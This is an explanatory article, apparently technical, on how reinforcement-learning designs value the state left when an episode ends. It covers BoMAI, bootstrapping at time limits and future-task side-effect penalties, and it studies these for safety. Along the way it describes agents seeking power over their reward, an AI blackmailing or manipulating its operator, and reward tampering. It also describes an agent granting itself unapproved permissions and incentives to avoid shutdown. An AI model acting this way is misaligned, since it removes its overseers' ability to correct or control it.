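# Valuing the state of the world after an episode ends in short-horizon reinforcement learning

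## What does an agent trained on short episodes ignore?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Training is often divided into episodes, which are separate stretches of interaction such as one game, one delivery or one conversation. The algorithm totals the reward for each episode separately, so events after an episode ends don't affect its total. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for a clean floor at the end of an hour loses no reward if it leaves a tap running and the floor floods later.

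Designers can try to make an agent account for what happens after an episode by putting a value on the state in which the episode ends. That value might be a penalty for damage, an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, an overseer's forecast, or the result of an automatic check. Other methods restrict where the agent may stop, or count safety costs further ahead than reward. But some designers want short episodes, because an agent that gains nothing from the future has little reason to seek power over it. Putting a value on the final state may bring that reason back. This is now a practical issue for language models that work as agents. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the length of time they can keep working grew from minutes to hours in two years, and their tasks still outlast any one episode.

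### The return and its missing term

At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, a description of everything that affects what happens next. The agent uses its policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions, to choose an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines an episodic task as one that stops when the system enters a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward. A new episode may then begin from a new initial state. Episode length can vary, as in a conversation with a chatbot. If the length $T$ is fixed and known in advance, the task is a finite-horizon problem.

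The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T-1} r_u \, \gamma^{u-t}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The reward at step $t$ counts in full, the next is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on up to the last reward in the sum, at step $T-1$. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$.

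The horizon is how far ahead consequences count in what the agent is trained to maximise. Discounting limits it by gradually reducing the weight of later rewards. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a discount factor of $1 - 1/n$ suits an agent that expects to last about $n$ steps, so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. The end of the episode also limits the horizon, but abruptly, because the return is zero from step $T$ onwards.

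To see what the abrupt limit leaves out, write $F(s_T)$ for a terminal value, meaning any score given to the state in which the episode ends. The return from the start is then

$$G_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T F(s_T)$$

The standard episodic return omits the second term, which is equivalent to setting $F$ to zero for every state. If an office robot collects identical rewards in two runs but leaves the office tidy in one and on fire in the other, the returns can differ only by $\gamma^T$ times the difference in terminal value. Because $F$ is zero everywhere, the returns are equal, and in this sense the agent is indifferent between all final states.

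An agent that is indifferent to what happens after step $T$ has no reason to start a fire, but it also has no reason to give up reward to prevent later damage. If a run that ends in a fire collects 0.01 more reward than a careful run, it has the higher return, however much the fire destroys after step $T$. Outside training, the damage to the office would last. More training does not help where each episode starts from a fresh state, because the reset removes the damage before it can lower any reward.

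Damage that reduces reward within the episode still counts. A fault made at step 2 of 100 may well reduce the agent's reward, while one made at step 99 probably will not. A terminal value of zero is also sometimes correct, as in chess, where no further reward is possible after checkmate. It is wrong when a time limit interrupts a task that would have continued, so the field distinguishes termination (the task is over) from truncation (the time limit was reached).

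All of this describes what training rewards, but a trained system may pursue something else. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode roughly as the period whose consequences training directly pressures a model to care about. A model could still develop longer-term goals in some other way.

### Why some designers want a short horizon

The case for short horizons starts from a concern about agents that plan far ahead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that plans over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do. If its objective is to maximise reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it when it gets the opportunity. The researchers think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, so they propose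 that developers should not be allowed to build such agents.

The length of the horizon matters to this argument because taking control usually requires effort now and brings reward later. An agent whose episode ends before that reward arrives has no reason to make the effort. Theorems about power-seeking are consistent with this, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the discount factor is close to 1.

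A short horizon may also have more ordinary advantages. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. This makes it easier for overseers to foresee bad outcomes from its actions. Mistakes in how the reward function treats events in the far future also have no immediate effect on safety, because the agent's plans never reach those events. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) uses short-horizon training to counter reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designers did not intend) that takes many steps to set up, but it does not guarantee that this hacking won't occur.

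### Boxed Myopic AI

The most thorough version of the idea is a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). "Myopic" means that BoMAI maximises reward for the current episode only. At step $j$ of episode $i$, with $m$ steps to an episode, the quantity it maximises is

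$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right]$$

which contains no term for episode $i+1$ or anything later.

Myopia alone would not make an agent ignore the outside world. An agent with an internet connection and a one-hour episode could spend the first half hour gaining control of the machine that issues its rewards, and the second half hour collecting them. BoMAI therefore runs on a computer disconnected from any network, in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer completes the episode before the door opens, giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

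Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI is safe because it chooses actions only for reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when all of that episode's reward has already been given. No particular effect on the outside world therefore helps it get more reward, and power there is useless to it. They call such an agent "unambitious". The sealed room makes the end of the episode a physical event rather than only a convention in the training code.

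The argument that an agent trained on short episodes ignores what happens afterward has a gap. The rewards are stored in computer memory, which can be changed later. A clever agent might try to trick the operator into starting some outside process that later tampers with the stored numbers. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience can't rule out that this would work, because "my reward is what the operator gives" and "my reward is what the computer has stored" fit the data equally well.

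BoMAI plans with whichever model of the world it finds most probable. To remedy the problem, Cohen and colleagues designed it to treat a model as less probable the more memory the model needs during an episode. Memory used between episodes is not penalized. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can postpone updating it, so it needs less memory and should be judged more probable. An agent that plans with such a model expects to gain nothing by influencing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

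The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than a true model of the world. The evidence for this is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), an extended version of the work, compares the number of variables in the state of ten standard control tasks with the width of the smallest neural network that had scored above the median on each. Widths rose from 8 for a task with three variables to 1,600 for a task with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400, so width evidently depends on a task's difficulty as well as its size. None of the comparisons was between a room and the same room plus the world outside it. The paper presents the data as preliminary.

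The result also applies only in the long run, once BoMAI's beliefs have settled. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. BoMAI also can't be built as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Two of its three designers have since grown more guarded about the general approach. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list myopia among proposed remedies and discuss their biggest concerns with each.

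Even if the proof is correct, it covers only the incentive to gain power in the outside world. BoMAI still has no reason to leave that world in good condition. It has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which needs to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens damage outside unless it receives high reward. It would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, because it places no value on the outside world. They think the danger is modest, since the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

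A forum critique, *How BoMAI Might fail*, grants that the design adds some marginal safety but warns that the operator might leave the room with a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AIs want. Such an argument would be an excellent way for the agent to obtain reward inside the room, and its effect on everyone outside would not count toward the agent's return. The operator's state of mind is part of the final state, which is assigned a terminal value of zero.

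### A running example and two tests

The following example and its numbers are invented. A software agent has one episode to restore a company's failed payment service, and it can do so in three ways.

- QUICK switches off the component that is causing the failure. This earns 10 and leaves a fault that costs 4 in every later period.
- CAREFUL repairs the component and leaves everything else as found. This takes longer and earns 8.
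- EXPAND repairs the component too, but the agent also grants itself extra permissions and keeps them. This earns 7. The permissions make later work easier, which is worth 2 in every later period.

Each later period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. The weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9, so a lasting effect is worth nine times its amount per period.

| Option | Reward in the episode | Effect per later period | Lasting effect | Sum |
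|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 10 | −4 | −36 | −26 |
| CAREFUL | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| EXPAND | 7 | +2 | +18 | 25 |

Without a terminal value, only the first column counts, so the agent chooses QUICK. As with the running tap, it gains 2 during the episode and somebody else loses 36 after it ends.

Counting the lasting effects in full drops QUICK to last place, but it also makes EXPAND the winner. The company would presumably prefer CAREFUL, because it never granted the permissions and an agent that holds them is harder to correct or shut out. The +18 leaves out these concerns because it measures only what the permissions add to the agent's own later rewards.

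A smaller extension of the horizon does no better here. If the return includes just one further period, QUICK is worth 6.4, CAREFUL 8 and EXPAND 8.8, so the best choice changes from QUICK directly to EXPAND. This depends partly on the numbers. If the permissions were worth 1 per period, CAREFUL would be worth the most with one further period and EXPAND with two.

Any method of valuing the final state must therefore stop the agent from choosing QUICK without leading it to choose EXPAND. A terminal value of zero avoids EXPAND but doesn't stop QUICK. The same is true of BoMAI, because it receives no reward for permissions that become useful only after the door opens and no penalty for faults that appear only then. Counting every lasting effect in full stops QUICK but leads the agent to choose EXPAND.

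## Does estimating value beyond a time limit make an agent care what happens next?

Reinforcement learning software already includes a common method for valuing a final state, though researchers devised it to improve training, not to make agents careful. Many simulated tasks have no natural end. A robot that has learned to walk could keep walking, but researchers usually stop it after a fixed number of steps and restart it from a new position so that it meets more varied situations. Without a correction, the learning algorithm treats the stop as the end of all reward. The correction, called bootstrapping, adds the agent's own estimate of the reward that would have followed.

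### Termination, truncation and the learning target

Gymnasium is an open-source library that connects learning algorithms to simulated tasks. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car that would crash just past the line loses nothing, because the crash never happens. If the finish is a truncation instead, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race would continue, so it drives more safely near the end but earns less reward within the race.

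According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post from the Farama Foundation, which publishes the library, a time limit built into the task counts as a termination rather than a truncation, and the agent then needs to know how much time remains. Truncation may also occur without a time limit, such as when a robot leaves its test area, if the boundary is only a physical restriction and not part of the task.

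The distinction affects learning through one number. Suppose the agent acts in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$. The algorithm then moves $\hat{v}(s)$, its estimate of the value of $s$, towards a target $y$:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

In an endless task that gives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, every state has a value of 100. The correct target at a time limit is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the software reports the time limit as a termination, the target is 1. The same state has a target near 100 when it occurs mid-episode, so the estimate settles between 1 and 100.

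Bootstrapping sets the terminal value in the return, $F(s_T)$, to the estimate $\hat{v}(s_T)$. If the estimate is accurate, the agent maximises the return it would have collected if the episode had never stopped. Its horizon then depends only on the discount factor, not on the time limit.

### The tests by Pardo and colleagues

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues named this practice partial-episode bootstrapping and tested it in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In one of their toy problems, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. Without this bootstrapping, an agent that knows the time limit counts only the rewards before the limit, so it learns to wait in A and jump at the last step.

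Pardo and colleagues treat the late jump as correct, since they use the problem to show why agents need to know the remaining time. Bootstrapping would make staying in A better than jumping. With a discount factor of 0.99, being in the trap is worth −100, so the last-step jump has a target of 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.

They ran a fuller comparison in a gridworld, a small grid of cells with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, staying put was free, and episodes lasted at most three steps from a random starting cell. They trained three agents:

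- The standard agent treated the time limit as a termination and did not know the remaining time. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
- The agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it had enough steps, and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The bootstrapping agent always headed for the goal worth 50, including from cells more than three steps away.

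The bootstrapping agent could learn this without making the whole trip in one episode. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, the reward minus the penalty for the move. A cell one step further out is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5, and so on. Each short episode extends these estimates at least one cell farther from the goal.

The remaining tests used simulated robots and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Hopper is a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When it was given the 300-step limit of an episode, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall had the simulation continued. With bootstrapping, Hopper learned from 200-step episodes to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step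 episodes and evaluated them for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO on both, and also in a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, with 50 steps per training episode and 1,000 in evaluation.

In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Reda, Tao and van de Panne later found significant improvements with a different algorithm. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often.

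This is good evidence that bootstrapping can extend an agent's horizon far beyond its training episodes, but weaker evidence that it makes the agent care about the world. Hopper stays upright because falling would end its reward, and none of these experiments measured damage to anything the reward left out.

### How current software handles the two endings

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used to report the end of an episode with a single signal called "done". A separate field recorded whether a time limit had ended the episode, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on a popular learning algorithm and found that only one handled time limits correctly. The foundation replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". It rejected designs compatible with old code because that code would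 have kept running with the error.

The change to the learning target is small. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, older programs multiplied the next state's estimated value by one minus "done", and the corrected ones multiply it by one minus "terminated". The target therefore still includes that value when an episode is truncated.

Distinguishing termination from truncation is now ordinary practice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows it as standard, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks it as the most consequential implementation detail in the field. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library for computing learning targets quickly on graphics processors, which uses zero after a termination and a separately supplied value after a truncation. The value must be supplied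 separately because the next state in the stored data belongs to a new episode. Zehnder notes, however, that PufferLib 3.0, a fast training library, has a single "done" signal and no way to supply this value.

Gymnasium's built-in time limit reports a truncation when an episode runs out of time, so a standard algorithm would train the agent to value what comes afterwards. A designer who wants a myopic agent, such as BoMAI, would need the end of the episode to be reported as a termination instead.

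### The payment service with bootstrapping

In the running example, an accurate estimate gives the same sums as counting every lasting effect in full. If the whole episode is treated as one step, the fault left by QUICK gives its final state a value of −40, so its target is 10 + 0.9 × (−40) = −26. CAREFUL stays at 8. The permissions kept by EXPAND give its final state a value of +20, which brings its target to 25. EXPAND again has the highest target, because the value function adds up all expected reward without separating harm avoided from advantage gained. The gridworld agent does the same when it accepts a penalty for moving now to reach a prize after the time limit. The researchers wanted this behavior in a gridworld, but taking permissions that nobody granted has the same structure.

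With these numbers, lowering the discount factor never makes CAREFUL the single best option. QUICK scores highest at any discount factor below one third, and EXPAND scores highest at any above it. At exactly one third, all three options score 8. If the permissions were worth 1 per period instead of 2, CAREFUL would score highest between one third and one half. But a designer could aim for that range only if they knew in advance how large the harms and advantages were.

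### What the estimate can miss

The calculation above assumed a perfect estimate. The next table shows how the scores change under other assumptions.

| What the estimate assumes | QUICK | CAREFUL | EXPAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward registers every effect, and the same agent carries on | −26 | 8 | 25 |
| The reward does not register the fault | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| A successor leaves both the fault and the permissions alone | −26 | 8 | 7 |
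| Nothing is known about later periods, so the estimate stays at zero | 10 | 8 | 7 |

A value function predicts reward, so it accounts for a lasting harm only if that harm would lower the agent's reward. If the fault costs customers money but never lowers the agent's reward, QUICK keeps its full 10. EXPAND still gets credit for the permissions, because they raise the agent's later reward. With an incomplete reward function, a terminal value can therefore leave out the harm while still giving the agent a motive to gain power, which is worse than having no terminal value.

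The estimate also depends on who acts after the time limit. Pardo and colleagues define it as the value under the agent's own policy, which assumes that the same agent keeps acting. Suppose the agent has learned to repair such faults at the start of the next period, at a cost of 1 and before they do harm. QUICK then scores 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 and beats CAREFUL because the estimate assumes a later repair, even though the fault will remain if the agent actually stops at the limit.

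The credit for EXPAND depends on the same assumption, because the permissions are worth 18 only if the agent is there to use them. If a successor ignores them and also leaves the fault unrepaired, CAREFUL wins. Ordinary bootstrapped estimates are not based on such a successor, but an overseer could supply one that is.

Resets cause a different problem, because the algorithm learns the value of a state from what follows it during training, and nothing follows a state that occurs only at the end of an episode. In the trap problem, the agent can learn how bad state B is because it sometimes jumps early and then receives the penalties. If it could reach B only at the last step, it would never receive them. In a table of values that starts at zero, the value of B would stay at zero, and the agent would jump. A neural network would estimate B's value by generalising from other states, but no experience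 would correct that estimate.

Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and that short episodes from a fixed start may not explore enough to provide them, so they recommend varying the starting state. This probably works well for Hopper, where later hops look much like earlier ones. It would not help with a fault that first does damage a month later if every episode lasts an hour and then resets.

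Research on robot manipulation shows how much the estimate depends on what other episodes contain. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) presents a method for judging policies from recorded episodes, some of which ran out of time. States in the episodes that ran out of time have a pessimistic value of 1 by default. Bootstrapping improves that value if a later state also appeared in a successful episode, which is most useful for policies that often recover from mistakes. The method did best on the paper's measure for successes and worst on its measure for failures, and the paper attributes both results to bootstrapping. Estimates made more optimistic by successful episodes therefore seem a poor way to detect damage.

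One remedy is to observe more of what happens after the time limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes running episodes past their nominal limit until the discounted reward not yet counted is below a chosen tolerance. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, this takes 459 extra steps. The longer run can still only reveal consequences that the simulation includes.

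Records of a world that never resets can also provide evidence about what happens after an episode ends. Peng, Gong and He (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Financial Index Tracking*, train an agent to make a portfolio follow a stock index, a task with no natural end. They cut decades of daily prices into training episodes with random starting dates and estimate the value of each episode's last state. The last day of one episode can fall in the middle of another, so the data include what the market did next. But recorded prices can't respond to the agent's trades, so they provide no evidence about any lasting effect of its trading on the market.

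### Setting the terminal value too low on purpose

Overestimating the value of a final state can do more harm than underestimating it. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) considers episodes that stop because a robot has failed. The standard target gives the failed state a value of zero. Whether this discourages failure depends on the other rewards. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100 and failing on the first step is worth −1, so the agent learns to fail as fast as it can.

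Kobayashi's method keeps the estimated value of the final state, $V'$, and subtracts a deduction $\tilde{U}$ that is never negative:

$$y = r + \gamma V' - \tilde{U}$$

The deduction grows with the size of the change in estimated value over the last step, $V' - V$, and of the difference between $V$ and $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is what the agent would collect if the last reward repeated forever. At a discount factor of 0.99 and Kobayashi's default setting, the deduction is roughly one eighth of the sum of their absolute values. Both differences are near zero when the robot is in a steady state, such as holding a target position, so the method mostly penalises abrupt endings.

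In one simulation the agent balanced a double pendulum, with all rewards shifted below zero. Kobayashi trained it 12 times per method with each of two learning algorithms. Under the algorithm based on PPO, the average score was 36 with a terminal value of zero, 61 with plain bootstrapping and 6,020 with the deduction. Under the other algorithm, the scores were 36, 6,443 and 8,132, in the same order. But in a cart-balancing task with rare rewards, the second algorithm averaged 66 with the deduction and 135 with plain bootstrapping, though results varied widely between runs.

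Kobayashi also tested a real robot that hung from a bar and had to swing with its joints in step. An episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere, but the reward did not depend on current. With a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to trigger the failure quickly. With plain bootstrapping, it kept failing because it had no incentive to avoid unsafe currents. Only the version with the deduction learned to swing while keeping the current down. Each method had just three training runs, so the result is only suggestive.

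The deduction can therefore discourage a harm that the reward function omits if the harm ends the episode, but someone has to foresee the harm and write the stopping rule. Nobody has done so in the payment service, and the fault appears only after a time limit. Kobayashi did not apply the deduction to time limits in the robot test and suggests excluding them more generally. The agent then uses ordinary bootstrapping there.

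Even if a designer applied it there, the size of the deduction would depend on how abruptly the estimated value changed, regardless of whether the value came from good work or from extra permissions. CAREFUL would score higher only if the deduction for EXPAND were more than 17 points larger than the one for CAREFUL. Unlike a capped penalty, the reduced terminal value can still be positive, so the agent can earn credit for permissions it keeps.

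## How can an agent be scored on what its final state leaves possible?

Bootstrapping misses damage that does not affect the task reward. Designers could instead score the final state by what an agent could still achieve from there. Breaking a vase may not lower the reward for crossing a room, but it rules out every later task that needs the vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a reward that a program can compute without a list of forbidden damage.

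### Credit for an unknown second task

The method treats the current task as the first of two. The environment does not reset between them, so the second task starts from the state the agent left behind. The second task is to reach a goal state, which earns a reward of 1. The agent does not know which state will be the goal, and every state is equally likely.

The agent never has to carry out the second task. At each step $t$ it receives an auxiliary reward, on top of the reward for the current task, that depends on how achievable the possible second tasks are:

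$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i P(i)\, V_i(s_t), \qquad V_i(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s_t)}\right]$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $N_i(s_t)$ is the number of steps the best policy for task $i$ needs to reach its goal from $s_t$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $V_i$ is 1 if the agent is already at the goal, about 0.90 if the goal is ten steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If the agent breaks the only vase, $V_i$ becomes 0 for every task whose goal state contains an intact vase.

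The factor $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s_t$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues, so $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the second task begins now. The discounted weights then add up to 1 however long the episode lasts. If its surroundings stay equally useful, the agent receives the same total whether it finishes early or late.

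The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. If it is too low, the agent still scores higher by breaking the vase to save a few steps. If it is too high, the agent will refuse to make an omelette because that destroys eggs. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest value at which the agent still completes its task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this kind of tuning can fail, because a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

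An older approach, which rewards the agent for staying able to return to its starting state, is the special case where that return is the only possible second task. It stops working when the current task is irreversible. If the task requires breaking an egg, for example, the agent loses its whole auxiliary reward by breaking it, and then gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

### The incentive to interfere

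This basic reward causes problems in any world where things happen without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along the belt until a person at the end eats it. No future task involving the dish is possible after that. The agent can keep those tasks possible by taking the dish off the belt, so the auxiliary reward gives it a reason to deprive the person of a meal.

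They call this an interference incentive and define it using a baseline, the default course of events, such as the agent doing nothing. Suppose the current task gives no reward, so the agent collects only the auxiliary reward. If some policy then collects more reward than the baseline policy, the auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive, because the agent gains by departing from the default even though no task justifies doing so.

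Their smallest example has two states. The world starts in $x_0$. Under the baseline it moves to $x_1$ at the first step and can never return, but the agent can also choose an action that keeps it in $x_0$. From $x_0$ the agent can reach both states, while from $x_1$ it can reach only $x_1$. The auxiliary reward at the very start is the same either way. After that, the totals are

$$\text{baseline: } \gamma\beta\, P(1) \qquad\qquad \text{staying in } x_0\text{: } \gamma\beta\,\big[P(0) + \gamma P(1)\big]$$

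Staying earns more whenever $P(0) > (1-\gamma)P(1)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains by interfering unless $x_1$ is at least 100 times as likely as $x_0$ to be the next goal.

The basic future-task reward is also close to a reward for power. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that will learn its true goal only at some later step. They prove that the best policy until then trades off expected reward against power, meaning the agent's average ability to achieve the goals it might turn out to have. The basic future-task reward is approximately a special case of this trade-off. They caution that maximising power may be a bad idea in an environment shared with people.

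### Credit only for what was possible anyway

To remove the interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues credit the agent only for tasks that would also have been achievable by default. Alongside the real agent, the method imagines a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode and is now in state $b_t$. Both head for the goal of task $i$, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The reward comes only when both are there:

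$$V_i(s_t, b_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(b_t))}\right]$$

If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can never reach a goal that includes the dish, so saving the dish earns nothing. The new formula also changes the result in the two-state example. With equally likely goals, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\beta = 1$, staying in $x_0$ earned 0.985 under the old formula and earns 0.490 under the new one. The baseline earns 0.495 under both.

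In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result, $V_i(s_t, b_t)$ is simply the smaller of $V_i(s_t)$ and $V_i(b_t)$. The method then creates the same incentives as relative reachability, a penalty from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. That penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, each taken as a possible goal:

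$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_i \max\big(V_i(b_t) - V_i(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

For each goal, the penalty equals $V_i(b_t)$ minus the smaller of the two values. The agent cannot influence $V_i(b_t)$, so raising the reward is equivalent to lowering the penalty.

Relative reachability is a capped penalty, a terminal value that falls when the final state is worse than the baseline and never rises above zero. The cap applies to each goal separately, so an agent cannot offset breaking a vase by making something else possible. Empowerment measures an agent's overall control over its surroundings, so a penalty on losing it could miss such a swap.

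Krakovna and colleagues prove that the new reward creates no interference incentive in a deterministic world. The larger of the two step counts is never below the reference agent's own count, so no policy can earn more for any task than the baseline policy does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the payment service has 14 equally likely follow-up tasks, and that the agent gets a credit of 1 for each one that is still possible. By default, 10 are possible. CAREFUL preserves those 10, the fault left by QUICK blocks 4 of them, and the permissions kept by EXPAND add 4 more.

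| Option | Reward in the episode | Tasks still possible | Score without a baseline | Score with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 10 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| CAREFUL | 8 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| EXPAND | 7 | 14 | 21 | 17 |

Without a baseline, CAREFUL is not the best option at any weight, because it beats QUICK only if each task is worth more than 0.5 and beats EXPAND only if each is worth less than 0.25. With the baseline, CAREFUL is the best option at every weight above 0.5. No discount factor produced this result for the bootstrapped value.

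Comparing the final state with a baseline is harder when the environment is random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that stands still in a room while a person may walk in, and 10% of the time the person knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to break the vase, and should avoid breaking it itself the rest of the time. It therefore needs to know what would have happened in this episode, but the vase would usually be intact in a randomly sampled baseline, even when the person was about to break it. In a simulator, a designer could run the baseline with the same random numbers as the real episode. Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator, and they leave the proof for random environments to future work.

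Lindner and colleagues add that many real environments are chaotic, so any ordinary movement makes the world differ from the baseline in many small ways. A heavily weighted penalty then makes the agent do nothing, while a lower weight lets it do harm that the penalty cannot distinguish from these small differences. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories. As far as they knew, nobody had yet implemented this.

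### From the start of the episode or from the last step?

The method runs the baseline policy from the start of the episode, which Krakovna and colleagues call the initial mode. The stepwise mode instead compares against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for just the last step. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise mode in 2018 but recommended the initial mode in 2020, because the stepwise mode misses some delayed harm.

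If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so a step-by-step comparison with inaction misses the damage. Stepwise methods therefore usually simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after its action and what would happen if it did nothing instead of it, and penalise the difference. This penalises dropping the vase, but it doesn't work in every case.

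Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. In the stepwise mode, the forecast includes a broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. At the next step, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase has become the default. Closing the door takes effort and earns no reward, so the agent leaves it open. The initial mode instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left, the door is shut and the vase is intact. The agent loses reward if the vase breaks, so it has a reason to close the door.

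But the initial mode can also make an agent undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In a test from the 2018 paper, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under many of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back. Relative reachability avoided this when it counted only permanent losses, but not when it also counted delays, as the future-task reward does.

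Closing the door is also offsetting, but the designer wants the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues propose to keep the initial mode and use the task reward to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent accept other damage, and that many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward. They add that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down, which is the kind of incentive that short episodes were meant to remove. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is unsolved. The stepwise mode remains in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), partly because it never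 penalises the same action twice.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in small gridworlds, each built to expose one fault:

- In Sushi, the agent can walk straight to its goal or take a longer path on which it removes the dish from the belt.
- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. (This is not the conveyor-belt test.)
- In Box, a box blocks the way. The short route pushes it into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one pushes it to where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state exactly.
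- In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins among as many boxes, and the fastest routes leave the boxes stuck. Collecting a coin is itself irreversible.

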